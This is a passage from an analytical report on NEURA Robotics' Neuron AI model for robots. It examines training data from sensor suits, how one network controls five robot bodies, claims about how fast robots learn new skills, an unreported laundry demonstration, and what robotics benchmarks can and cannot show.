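This source could be the largest because a person in a suit can record data without a robot. If 1,000 of the workers whom NEURA and its partners are equipping each recorded four useful hours a day, they would produce 4,000 hours a day, about ten times the generous estimate for the Munich hall. They would also record in real factories, with the tools and habits of experienced workers.

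But a suit records how the person's joints moved rather than motor commands, so software has to convert the recording into movements that a robot could make. This step is called retargeting. The software usually works out where the person's wrist was and which way it pointed, then calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's wrist in the same place. For a two-fingered gripper, it can set the opening to the distance between the person's thumb and index finger.

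Much of the detail in a person's hand movements is lost when they are transferred to a robot gripper. A human hand has more than 20 movable joints, while a simple gripper can only change its width. A worker can roll a screw between thumb and finger to line it up with a hole, but the gripper can't. The robot would have to turn its whole wrist instead, and the recording contains no example of that movement.

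Force is harder to convert than position. When a worker presses a lid shut, the hand hardly moves once it touches the lid, however hard the worker pushes. Robot arms of the kind described earlier push harder the further they are from their target, so to press on the lid, the robot needs a target slightly below it, where the worker's hand never went. The touch sensors in NEURA's gloves could supply the missing force information if the company can translate pressure on a glove into pressure on a robot's fingertip. This is an advantage over plain video, though NEURA has published no measurements of how much it helps.

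In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested how much recordings of people, without touch data, help a robot model. The researchers treated people as another kind of robot, with hand positions as the actions. They then tested the robot on things that only the human recordings had shown. For example, the robot's own recordings showed it putting eggs into cartons, but only the people had sorted the eggs by colour. Adding the human recordings nearly doubled performance in such cases.

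A model with little previous training on robots gained almost nothing from the human recordings, while one trained on many scenes, tasks and robot bodies gained much more. The researchers suggest that the more broadly trained model represents a human hand and a robot's gripper in similar ways, so what it learns about one applies to the other. If the same is true of Neuron AI, NEURA can't replace its Gyms with workers in suits, because the model needs robot recordings to benefit from the human ones.

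Nvidia's *EgoScale*, from 2026, used far more human data, training a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video with hand movements marked. The model's error in predicting hand movements fell steadily as the hours of video increased. After further training on a smaller set of matched human and robot recordings, the model controlled a robot hand with 22 joints. Its average success rate was 54% higher than that of a model trained without the initial human video.

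At 4,000 hours a day, NEURA's thousand workers would pass that total within six days. The suits could therefore become the most valuable of the three sources, especially for robots with humanlike hands. Their data would be less useful for robots with simple grippers, which Neuron AI also has to control.

### Which five robots?

NEURA did not name the five robots in its launch announcement. According to an unconfirmed list, they are the 4NE1 Gen 3, the 4NE1 Gen 4, a wheeled version of the 4NE1 and two other robots with two arms.

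The list is plausible. Infobae reported that Neuron AI controls the Gen 4, and NEURA used a 4NE1 in its laundry demonstration. Customers in Munich can also train single arms, but nothing in the reports shows that those arms run on Neuron AI.

If the list is right, the five robots have a lot in common. Each has two arms ending in a hand or gripper, and probably cameras above the arms. The Gen 4 has the same general shape as its predecessor.

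The difference between legs and wheels may matter less to the model than it seems. In many humanoids, a separate controller handles balance. It receives a command such as "forward at half a metre per second" and works out the steps. A wheeled base can take the same command, which needs only three numbers: speed forwards, speed sideways and rate of turning. NEURA hasn't said whether Neuron AI moves the 4NE1's legs directly. If it doesn't, the model has to handle five versions of an upper body on a moving base.

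The list also leaves out the single arms and mobile carts that bring in most of NEURA's revenue, so a factory that already owns a NEURA arm would need separate evidence that Neuron AI works on that arm.

### How one network controls different joints

Even similar robots need different commands. A pair of six-jointed arms with grippers needs 14 numbers for each action, while a pair of seven-jointed arms with five motors in each hand needs 24. A neural network normally outputs a list of fixed length, so developers have to reconcile the two lengths if one model is to control both pairs.

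Black and colleagues padded π0's actions with zeros so that every action had 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in their collection, which had two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that went up and down. A robot with a single arm used seven of the places and had zeros in the rest. Developers can ignore the error in the unused places during training, so the model isn't trained to predict movements for joints that don't exist. The drawback is that the fourth number may control an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another, so the model has to learn what the number does on each robot and recognise which robot it is controlling.

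Nvidia avoids this confusion in GR00T by giving each type of robot its own output layer as well as the separate encoder described earlier. These layers are tiny compared with the network that all the robots share. Converting 24 joint readings into a token of 2,048 numbers takes about 49,000 parameters, in a model with billions. But the layers for a new robot start out untrained, so the robot can't do anything useful until they have been trained on some of its own recordings.

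The model can also output where the hands should go and let conventional software calculate the joint angles. For example, if an arm with two 30-centimetre links has to reach a point 30 centimetres ahead of its shoulder and 30 centimetres up, it can keep its upper link level and bend its elbow by 90 degrees. If the upper link is 40 centimetres long instead, the arm has to raise it by about 2 degrees and bend the elbow by about 107. The hand position is the same in both cases, so the model can give both arms the same command.

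This makes a skill much easier to share, as long as both robots can reach the point. It doesn't determine where the elbow goes, which matters when an arm reaches inside a washing machine. It also doesn't solve the problem of controlling the hands, since "close the gripper" isn't enough instruction for five fingers.

Developers can combine these methods, and NEURA hasn't said which it uses. Separate layers would also let it handle any differences between the touch sensors on its robots' hands.

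### Does a skill learned on one robot help another?

A single network can control five robots by holding a separate set of skills for each, without any of them learning from the others. This would still save NEURA some engineering work, but the larger potential benefit is that a skill recorded on one robot becomes available to the rest.

The first large test of this was *Open X-Embodiment* in 2023, for which 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The researchers trained Google's RT-2-X, a model with 55 billion parameters, on part of the collection. They then tested it on a Google robot, using tasks that were missing from that robot's own recordings but present in those of WidowX, a small arm used in many laboratories. RT-2, trained without the pooled data, succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without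 the WidowX recordings, it succeeded in 42.8%. Removing that one robot's recordings eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement, which is strong evidence that skills had transferred between robots.

Pooling data from different robots didn't always help. A much smaller model, RT-1-X, did better on average than the methods used by labs with little data of their own. But on robots that already had large datasets, it did worse than a model trained on that robot's data alone. The researchers concluded that RT-1-X was too small to learn well from so much varied data. NEURA hasn't published Neuron AI's size, so outsiders can't judge whether it has the same problem.

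Most of the robots in that experiment were single arms with simple grippers. In 2024, CrossFormer's developers trained one network on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and small drones. It performed about as well as models made for each type, so one network can evidently control very different bodies. But the developers didn't find that training on one type of robot helped much with the others.

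The closest published comparison for NEURA is Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It ran on three two-armed robots: ALOHA 2 (a pair of light tabletop arms), a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. Google DeepMind reported that tasks taught only to ALOHA 2 also worked on the other two, and vice versa. In 2026, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its training recordings of folding came from other robots. π0.7 did about as well as experienced operators folding with those arms for the first time.

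NEURA's claim is believable because other companies have already moved skills between two-armed robots that look less alike than two generations of the 4NE1. Running five such robots from one model would therefore not be a breakthrough in 2026, but it would let NEURA bring out a new humanoid without recording every task again.

### A test that would settle it

To find out whether its robots share skills, NEURA could choose a task and one of the five robots, such as the wheeled 4NE1, and train three versions of Neuron AI. One would have no recordings of the task from any robot. Another would have recordings from the other four robots only. The last would have the same number of recordings, all from the wheeled 4NE1 itself. The share of the skill that transfers is then

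(S_others − S_none) / (S_own − S_none)

where each S is the success rate of one version on the wheeled 4NE1. If the three rates were 20% with no recordings, 65% with recordings from the other robots and 80% with its own, the share would be 45/60, or 75%. A result near zero would mean that the network merely stores separate skills for each body. NEURA would have to repeat the test with each robot left out in turn, because a high score for the Gen 4 might come entirely from the Gen 3.

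A test of transfer between the robots should use a task that depends on touch. Cameras on the five robots probably produce similar pictures, so a task that needs only vision is the easiest to transfer. Plugging in a connector that has to click into place would show whether Neuron AI can apply what it learned with one set of fingertips to another.

NEURA should also include a robot from outside the five, such as its single-arm LARA, and compare the model with a much simpler method, in which software copies the recorded path of one robot's hand and calculates the joint angles the other needs to follow it. If that method worked just as well, the similarity between the robots, rather than the shared model, would explain most of the transfer.

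## How quickly can a robot learn a new job?

If skills carry over from one robot to another, NEURA has less to teach each time a customer brings in a new task. In its launch announcement, NEURA defined Time-to-Skill, its central measure of progress, as "how quickly a robot can learn a new task and perform it reliably". Customers will want to know this, but the definition is so loose that a single project can have several very different Time-to-Skill figures.

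### When does the clock start and stop?

The time a robot takes to learn a job depends on when timing starts, as a timeline in Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) shows. S1 is a robot model that takes a video of a person doing a task as its instruction, then attempts the task without fine-tuning. Soil, a pot, a watering can and a plant arrived at the American company's office at 8:54 one evening. Staff moved furniture and set up the scene, then recorded a demonstration from 9:16 to 9:22. The robot began potting the plant at 9:27.

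The learning time is 5 minutes if we count only the wait after the recording, or 11 minutes, the figure Skild AI quotes, if we include the demonstration. Both counts end when the robot starts to move, before anyone knows whether it can pot a plant reliably. A factory manager might therefore prefer to count from the arrival of the materials until the robot had made 20 test attempts. If each attempt took ten minutes, the upper limit for the tasks in Skild's demonstrations, the total would be 3 hours and 53 minutes.

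Learning time also depends on the required success rate. *FOMI* (2026) presents a device for recording demonstrations without a robot and uses it to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for tasks involving contact. The model succeeded in 42.0% of attempts after 25 demonstrations per task, 59.1% after 50 and 78.4% after 100. At the average recording speed, 25 demonstrations take about 14 minutes and 100 take about 56. A company that considered 40% reliable could therefore report a quarter of the recording time of a company that required 75%.

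The definition also has to include how new the task is. A robot that already puts bottles in a crate needs little teaching to handle a taller bottle, but much more to screw on the caps. The definition should also specify whether the hours are elapsed time or total working time, because four trainers with four robots can record 12 hours of demonstrations in three hours. NEURA would also need to give the number of robots it checked, because getting one robot to work at the bench where it trained is much easier than getting ten to work in different buildings.

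### From 60 hours to 14

The only training times attributed to NEURA so far come from a keynote by Reger, which IFA Berlin (2026) scheduled for 5 September. According to TecnoAndroid, training time had fallen from 60 to 14 hours in three months and would soon reach three or four. That forecast seems to be based on progress continuing at the same proportional rate, since another three months would bring training time down to 14 × 14/60, or about 3.3 hours.

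Reger compared this with the time it takes to train people. NEURA had looked at simple jobs in an industrial group with more than 350 plants, including some that even children could do, and found none that anyone could explain to a person in under three hours. A robot that learned in three or four hours would roughly match a human beginner on the simplest jobs, but one that needs 14 hours is still slower. Yet in August Reger had told Bloomberg that he could train a robot in a task faster than a person, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. On his September figures, that would be true only of jobs that take a person more than 14 hours, or almost two working days, to learn.

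TecnoAndroid doesn't say which tasks the robots learned, how often they succeeded or what the hours include. The hours could be elapsed time or the length of recorded demonstrations. A better model could explain the fall in hours, but so could more computers, more trainers or easier tasks.

TecnoAndroid is also the only known source for the hours, and some of its other figures are doubtful. It gives NEURA about 750 employees and a 2030 revenue target of about €30 billion, while *Physical AI* (Jendrischik, 2026), an article about the same keynote, gives more than 1,700 employees and €13 billion. "Thirteen" and "thirty" are easy to confuse in both English and German, and so are "fourteen" and "forty", so the reported fall from 60 to 14 hours may have been a fall to 40. That would be much less impressive, though 14 fits better with the forecast of three or four hours soon afterwards.

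NEURA gave no figure in hours at the launch less than six weeks later, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has reached three or four.

### From a customer's task to a trained skill

A company that wants a robot to put bottles into a packing machine first needs a place to train it. Inc. Russia reported that 12,000 companies had approached NEURA within a year and that NEURA had capacity for about 100 customers, so many of them could wait far longer for a training cell than the training itself would take.

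A trainer demonstrates the job in the cell, for example by controlling the robot with a sensor suit. The recordings go to a cloud data store, and fine-tuning begins. This works like the original training, except that the model has already learned to grasp and move objects.

NEURA hasn't said which parameters customers can change. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original ones alone and trains a small addition to each table of numbers in the network:

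W′ = W + BA

W is the original table, with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 2,048 and r = 16, W contains about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, or 1.6% as many. Training only B and A therefore requires much less memory than training W.

Buchner, who leads NEURA's foundation-model team, told Weights & Biases that his team then repeats a cycle of testing and retraining every day. The robot attempts the task, and the team works out what went wrong, records the missing data, retrains the model and checks it in simulation before returning to the real robot. If the bottles keep slipping at the machine's entrance, for example, the trainers can record more examples of that movement. A task that needs three rounds would take about three days, even if the computers ran for only a few hours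 each day. If Reger's 14 hours are elapsed time, the robots probably learned those tasks in a single round.

The customer can then put the finished skill on its own robots through the Neuraverse or, according to Buchner, sell it to others. A buyer might need no training time. Reger told McKinsey that customers can deploy apps directly from the platform's marketplace.

### How fast other robots learn

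Fourteen hours would not be especially fast by the standards of published research, if the tasks were comparable. In *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recording 50 remotely controlled demonstrations per task and fine-tuning on them together took 4.0 to 4.9 hours. The best fine-tuned model, Wall-OSS, then succeeded in 56% of attempts at tasks requiring skills missing from its earlier training.

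The researchers' own model, HOST, succeeded in 62% of attempts after watching one video of a person, which took an average of 29 seconds to make. Without changing its parameters, it estimates the robot's progress relative to the video, predicts what the robot's cameras should show next and works out movements that would produce that view. The 29 seconds exclude the model's earlier training on 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 videos of people. A customer wouldn't have to repeat that training for each task, so it is reasonable to leave it out of a Time-to-Skill.

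Training methods with similar success rates can need very different amounts of computing time. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) combines a short fine-tuning run with adjustments to how the model turns noise into movement. With five human demonstrations per task, the method adapted within minutes and averaged 71% success on 12 tasks. Fine-tuning alone reached similar success rates on the three tasks where the two were compared, but took a full day.

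The type of demonstration also matters. In *FOMI*'s experiments, 25 remotely controlled demonstrations raised π0.5 to 70.5%, while 50 recorded without a robot raised it only to 59.1%. Both sets take about half an hour to record, so remote control was the better use of that time if a robot was available. Recordings from NEURA's data suits may also improve a model less for the same recording time.

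Harder tasks can need hours of recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 75% success on four new tasks, including refilling a printer, after fine-tuning on an average of less than 10 hours of data per task. π0.5 reached 40% with the same data. Each model made only ten attempts per task.

| Model | Teaching material per task | Reported time per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, in *FOMI* | 100 demonstrations without a robot | About 1 hour of recording, plus fine-tuning | 78.4% |
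| π0.5, in *FOMI* | 25 remotely controlled demonstrations | About 30 minutes of recording, plus fine-tuning | 70.5% |
| Wall-OSS, tested by Chen and colleagues | 50 remotely controlled demonstrations | 4.0 to 4.9 hours, including fine-tuning | 56% |
| HOST, from Chen and colleagues | 1 video of a person | 29 seconds | 62% |
| *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* | 5 human demonstrations | Minutes to adapt | 71% |
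| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Less than 10 hours of data on average | Not stated | 75% |
| S1, from Skild AI | 1 video of a person | 11 minutes in one example | 66% of steps |
| NEURA's robots, according to TecnoAndroid | Not stated | 14 hours | Not stated |

S1's 66% is the success rate for each step, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. On a ten-step job with an independent 66% chance of success at each step, the robot would complete all ten without help only 1.6% of the time. S1 sometimes corrects its own mistakes, but a robot that needs human help during most jobs isn't ready to work alone.

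Even so, the video helped a great deal. A similar model given only written instructions succeeded in 9% of steps on the same kind of unfamiliar tasks. NEURA is developing a tool that would let people type in a task, according to TecnoAndroid. Skild's result suggests that typing will work much better for familiar jobs than for new ones.

Skild also fine-tuned the model that uses written instructions. It needed about 380 demonstrations to match what S1 achieved with a single video, and 2,000 to complete 86% of steps. NVIDIA, Skild's partner, estimates that a person would need 50 to 100 hours to record 380 demonstrations; at that rate, 2,000 would take roughly 260 to 530 hours. The last improvements in reliability can therefore take far longer than the first usable version of a skill, and even 86% may be too low for a factory.

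A good foundation model should reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new job. In simulated household tasks, *RoboCasa365* (2026) found that a version of GR00T with broad earlier training needed about a third as many examples of a new task as one without it. Skild AI points to other research in which models trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones once they had enough examples. Both can be true because earlier training helps most when examples are scarce. NEURA could make the same comparison to show how much, if at all, Neuron AI shortens learning time.

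### Copying a skill and checking it

Reger said at IFA that transferring a skill to a thousand machines takes one click, TecnoAndroid reported. This is believable because a trained skill is a file. A complete model the size of π0.7, with 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 10 gigabytes and downloads in 80 seconds over a one-gigabit connection. A LoRA addition 1.6% as large would take just over a second. Many robots can download the file at the same time.

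The check takes longer because robots have to do the job in real time. Suppose a group with 350 plants tests a new skill 50 times at each one, and every attempt takes three minutes, including putting the objects back. The testing would take two and a half hours per plant and 875 hours in total. The plants can run their tests at the same time, but each needs a robot, the right parts and someone to watch.

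The group could skip some of this if its plants were nearly identical. Skild AI tested how far a scene can change before a skill fails. It moved the objects up to 30 centimetres, swapped them for others with the same use, and rearranged them so that the robot had to do half its actions with the other arm. Models given written instructions coped with small shifts but not with changes that required new movements. When the robot had to switch arms, their performance fell up to three times as much as that of video-guided models. A packing machine that stands on the robot's left in one factory and on its right in another could therefore require new demonstrations as well as a new test.

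Learning one job can also make a robot worse at another. Chen and colleagues report that the strongest fine-tuned model's performance on tasks it had already mastered fell to 43%, while HOST kept its original performance. Keeping each skill as a separate addition avoids permanent damage, because the robot can unload BA and go back to W. But a new version of Neuron AI would change W. Additions trained for the old version may then no longer work, so customers would have to retest each skill and perhaps retrain it.

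Few developers report how long the whole process takes in a working factory. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026), which unveiled a wheeled humanoid called AIR in November, is an exception. The company says a person controls AIR remotely when it starts a job, and the robot learns from recordings of this until it can do the task itself, "typically within a month". The operator then remains available for situations the robot hasn't seen before. The company also advertises 98% reliability at handling cables, against a customer's target of 90%, but that result comes from a separate two-armed system.

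A month is about 50 times as long as Reger's 14 hours, but the two figures may measure different things. Embodied AI's month includes learning on the factory floor while a person does the job through the robot. NEURA's 14 hours may cover only the training in a Gym, before the robot reaches the customer's plant.

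## How good is Neuron AI, and how could anyone tell?

Neuron AI has no published success rates, so the best public evidence could have come from a live demonstration. NEURA Robotics announced that a 4NE1 robot would give an eleven-minute laundry demonstration during the three days of GTC Berlin in October 2026.

### Eleven minutes of laundry

The plan was for the robot to sort the laundry, load a washing machine, close the door and open it again, unload the machine and move the laundry to a dryer, all without human help. The sequence included no folding and presumably no washing, since even a quick wash usually takes longer than eleven minutes. Dry laundry would make the job easier, because wet clothes are heavier and cling to each other and to the drum.

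NEURA described the sequence as planning, multisensory perception, memory and physical action working together, but a robot could complete it with much less. If the steps always come in the same order, a simple counter can replace memory, because the robot always unloads the machine after reopening it. Touch and sound may not be essential either, since Physical Intelligence's π0 folded laundry in 2024 using only cameras and joint angles.

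As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an account of how the runs at NEURA's stand went, whether an eyewitness report, a video, or a count of runs or failures. Africanews' *Germany* (2026) covered the conference's live demonstrations, including fruit-sorting robot arms and several humanoids, but did not mention NEURA.

The robots that had trouble during Nvidia's keynote in Berlin were Microducks, made by the French company Pollen Robotics, not NEURA. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the four small, duck-shaped robots to take a nap. Three tipped over at once and the fourth needed more prompting, according to Gândul's *Miniroboții în formă de rățuște au făcut spectacol la Berlin*. *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* (Liang, 2026) also mentions a demonstration that exposed limits in motion control and in following instructions.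 This may well have been the same demonstration, and nothing connects it to NEURA.

The lack of reports about the laundry demonstration is weak evidence of how it went, because a flawless run isn't very newsworthy and a failure can go unnoticed for weeks, as NEURA's previous mishap on stage did.

### The fall at Computex

That mishap was the 4NE1's fall at the Computex fair in June 2026. TechSpot identified the robot as a Gen 3.5 and said the video had only recently surfaced. Qualcomm sent its explanation to reporters on 31 July, nearly two months after the fair.

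The explanation doesn't quite match what people saw. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026) quotes a Qualcomm statement that the robot had lowered itself to its knees in a controlled shutdown. But the article describes a sudden, noisy collapse that ended in a backbend, after which stagehands covered the robot with a cloth and carried it off. Both accounts could be partly true if the robot began to kneel and then toppled, but neither Qualcomm nor NEURA has published data from the robot that would settle the question.

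The fall can't be used to judge Neuron AI. NEURA launched the model four months later, and the reports don't identify the software that was controlling the robot. If Qualcomm is right that a communication fault caused the fall, the robot would have fallen even with a perfect model, because the model's commands would not have reached the motors. But customers need the whole robot to stay upright, so a fair test of the robot has to count failures like this one, whichever part caused them.

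### What a demonstration can prove

A perfect run of the laundry demonstration would prove that a 4NE1 can complete the whole sequence, at least in that place and with those clothes. A live run is better evidence than a video, because a company can film many attempts and publish the best. If a robot succeeds half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of yielding at least one good video.

One good run still leaves the success rate almost completely open. If a robot's true success rate is p, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. After n successes and no failures, the lowest rate they can't rule out is

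p_min = 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, a single successful run shows only that the success rate is above 5%. Ten successes in ten runs support a rate above about 74%. It takes 59 successes in a row to support a rate above 95%, and 299 to support one above 99%. One failure among the 59 runs would lower the 95% bound to about 92%.

The conference was long enough for NEURA to collect such evidence just by counting how many runs succeeded. If the stand was open for eight hours a day and each run took 15 minutes, including putting the clothes back, the robot could have made 96 runs in three days. If all of them had succeeded, NEURA could have said with good reason that the sequence works at least 97% of the time.

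Even 96 runs would have covered only one setting, with one washing machine, one floor and probably one set of clothes. NEURA could have recorded training data in a copy of the stand. It has also been practising since at least 2025, when a humanoid worked through a pile of laundry at its IFA stand, according to Gadget Flow's *NEURA Robotics Physical AI is heading to IFA 2026* (2026). The reviewer wanted to see the same demonstration with a shirt that somebody in the audience had brought from home, which would be a good test because NEURA couldn't have trained the robot on that shirt.

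Visitors would also have had trouble checking that no person was controlling the robot remotely. If Neuron AI runs in the cloud, cutting the network connection would not reveal a remote operator, because the robot would stop either way. An observer would have to watch the control room as well as the robot.

### Why long tasks fail

An eleven-minute task is hard mainly because it gives the robot many chances to fail. NEURA has not published the number of steps, but 40 is a reasonable guess. With ten pieces of clothing, the robot has to move each piece four times (into a sorted pile, into the washing machine, out of it, and into the dryer), or make about one move every 16 seconds.

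A robot that almost never seems to make a mistake can still spoil about a third of its loads. If each of the 40 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot can't recover from a mistake, the chance of a perfect run is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. At 99.9% per step, it is 96%.

The robot would complete the task far more often if it could recover from failed steps. The table shows how often it would complete all 40 steps if it noticed and corrected 90% of its failures.

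| Success at each step, first attempt | Full runs completed without recovery | Full runs completed if the robot corrects 90% of its failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 82% |
| 99% | 67% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.6% |

A clumsy robot that detects most of its mistakes therefore does better than a much more precise one that detects none. Touch, sound and memory ought to help with this, since a robot has to detect that a sock has slipped out of its hand before it can pick the sock up again.

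The steps aren't independent, because a tangled load can cause several failures in a row. If failures cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs finish without a mistake, and the robot does somewhat better than you would expect from multiplying the success rates of the steps.

Buchner, the head of NEURA's foundation-model team, seems to think that recovery still needs work. He told Weights & Biases that it would be "a truly special moment" to see a robot work on a task for twenty minutes, get stuck, and then ask what to do next or recover on its own. He said this before the Munich hall opened in October, which suggests that he had not yet seen it happen. A visitor to the laundry stand could have tested recovery by pulling a shirt back out of the drum while the robot was reaching for the next one.

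Other companies have published reliability figures for long runs. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a 99.5% success rate for Gobano's 18-hour towel-folding shift, at 68% of a person's throughput. If the shift produced one towel a minute, it would have had about five failures in 1,080 towels, enough to support a success rate above 99%. The shift covered only one task with one kind of object, but it measured how often the robot succeeds and how its speed compares with a person's, and NEURA's announcement includes neither figure.

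### Simulated tests

Developers can run far more attempts in a simulator than on a real robot. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can check automatically whether, for example, a cup ended up on a plate. It can also run hundreds of attempts overnight without breaking anything.

LIBERO, which appeared in 2023, is the simulated test that VLA developers quote most often. A robot arm carries out household tasks on a table or in a small kitchen. The usual score comes from four groups of ten tasks, which vary the arrangement of objects, the objects themselves, the goal and the length of the task. A model attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. Moo Jin Kim and colleagues reported 97.1% for their OpenVLA-OFT model in 2025, and other models have since scored about as well or better, so it is now almost impossible to tell good models apart by their LIBERO scores.

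The high scores are also fragile. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues changed one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the robot's starting position. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests suggested that the models were largely ignoring the instructions.

In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues found that models scoring above 90% on the standard test could fall to zero when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some models still reached out and grasped even when an irrelevant object had replaced the target. The standard test is so similar to the training data that a model can do well by memorising which movement belongs to which scene.

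A high LIBERO score for Neuron AI would therefore prove little. LIBERO has no sound, its usual version gives the model no touch readings, and its tasks need hardly any memory. The simulated memory tests described earlier, such as *RoboMME*, would be more informative about memory, one of NEURA's main claims, but they also leave out touch and sound.

### Shared tests on real robots

Comparing models on real robots is harder because laboratories have different robots, tables and lighting, and because each developer chooses the tasks for its own paper. Two projects from 2025 get around this in different ways.

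*RoboArena*, by Pranav Atreya, Karl Pertsch and colleagues, compares robot models directly. Seven universities use the same type of robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction and runs two models in turn without being told which is which. The evaluator then scores both attempts and says which was better. Since evaluators invent their own tasks, developers can't train for them.

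A statistical model turns these judgements into a ranking. In its simplest form, it gives each model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two strengths. If a is greater than b by 1, A wins 73% of the time. If B is stronger than a third model by the same amount, A should beat that third model 88% of the time, even if the two have never met. The first ranking used more than 600 comparisons among seven models, and a version of Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST came out on top. But the strengths are only relative. A model can lead the ranking and still fail at most of its tasks.

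*RoboChallenge* gives actual success rates. Its organisers run real robot arms of four types and have published 30 tabletop tasks, with demonstrations that developers can use for fine-tuning. Developers run their models on their own computers, which receive camera images and joint readings from the robots over the internet and send back movements. When the test opened in October 2025, π0.5 led with about 43%. By January 2026 the leader was Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, with about 50%. Newer models have probably raised the record since, but in that period good models were close to perfect in LIBERO's simulated tasks and failed about half the time on real tables.

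Neither test would show what is special about Neuron AI, because the test robots have no fingertip sensors or microphones and most of the tasks need little memory.

### Questions about pictures

A third approach tests models with questions about pictures, without any movement. ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), which Google introduced in 2025, has 400 multiple-choice questions, such as which way a gripper should move to reach a handle, or whether a task is finished. Google reports 87% for Gemini 4 Argon, its latest general AI model. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 48% in 2025.

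ERQA has only 400 questions, so the 87% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. More importantly, a model can correctly answer that the handle turns clockwise and still be unable to turn it. ERQA is useful for judging a planner like Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which outputs text. NEURA describes Neuron AI as a model that outputs actions, and it hasn't said whether the model can answer questions.

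| Test | What the model does | Published leading scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Controls a simulated arm | 97% or more since 2025 | Real physics, touch, sound, most uses of memory |
| *RoboArena* | Competes with another model on a real arm | Relative ranking only | Touch, sound, robots with two arms or legs |
| *RoboChallenge* | Controls real arms in 30 tabletop tasks | About 50% in January 2026 | Touch, sound, whole-body movement |
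| *RoboMME* | Does simulated tasks that require memory | 44.5% for the best model using its own memory | Touch, sound |
| ERQA | Answers questions about pictures | 87% for Gemini 4 Argon | All movement, touch, sound |

When reading any other ranking, including the AA-Robotics leaderboard, buyers can again check which robots it covers, whether developers could practise on the tasks, and whether any task requires touch, sound or memory.

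### What rivals publish

No large developer publishes everything a buyer would want to know. Google demonstrated Gemini Robotics 2 with a video of the humanoid Apollo cinching and tying a garbage bag. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near* reports that the robot had not trained on this task. Tying a bag with two robot hands is impressive, but the video shows only one bag, so it has the same weakness as a demonstration with one load of laundry.

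Nvidia makes it easiest for outsiders to check its work. It has released the weights of GR00T N1.6 for anyone to download. Physical Intelligence has also released the weights of π0 and π0.5, and it publishes detailed papers.

Figure, an American humanoid maker, publishes less than some developers but more than NEURA. When it introduced its Helix model in 2025, it said a slow part with 7 billion parameters guides a fast part with 80 million, which sends 200 commands a second. It also said it had trained the model on about 500 hours of recordings. A few months later, it reported that its robots handled each parcel in about four seconds and turned the barcode the right way about 95% of the time.

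| Company | Technical details | Performance figures | What outsiders can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Inputs and outputs of its robot models | Results on several robots; 87% on ERQA for Gemini 4 Argon | Some models, on Google's terms |
| Nvidia | Size, design and code of GR00T | Benchmark results | The full model, on their own robots |
| Physical Intelligence | Size, timing and training method of π0.7 | Success rates and comparisons with people | π0 and π0.5 in full; newer models through the cloud |
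| Figure | Size, speed and hours of data for Helix | Speed and accuracy at sorting parcels | Nothing |
| Skild AI | How S1 learns from a video | 66% of steps after one video | Nothing known |
| NEURA | Types of input and sources of data | None for Neuron AI | The model through NEURA's platform, as customers |

Sunday, a smaller American company that makes a home robot called Memo, also reports that its ACT-2 model folds laundry with 99.1% success in places where it has not trained. Sunday published a preview of the model on 17 July, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). Memo would get through a basket of 20 pieces of clothing without a failure 99.1% of the time if the figure applies to each basket, but 83% of the time if it applies to each piece.

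Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese-made robots steal the show at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid CyberOne fastens nuts in a car factory with a 98% success rate. At that rate, about one in ten parts with five nuts would have at least one failure, unless the robot tries again.

The companies produced all these numbers themselves, choosing the tasks and deciding what counted as success, so the numbers can't be used to rank the robots. But outsiders can still question them, for example by asking Sunday what its 99.1% refers to or by counting loose nuts at Xiaomi's factory, whereas NEURA hasn't released any numbers to question.

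### The case for saying nothing

NEURA has some good reasons to avoid public benchmarks. The shared tests use other companies' arms, mostly with simple grippers, while Neuron AI was trained for five NEURA robots with their own hands. On an arm without touch sensors or a microphone, the model would lose much of the input NEURA built it to use. A mediocre score would then mostly reflect the missing inputs, but NEURA would still have to explain it to customers.

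Benchmarks also distort what developers work on. A team that trains for LIBERO may produce a model that has memorised LIBERO, but NEURA's customers want robots that can fill bottles and stack boxes. Published scores soon go out of date when a developer retrains its model as often as NEURA does.

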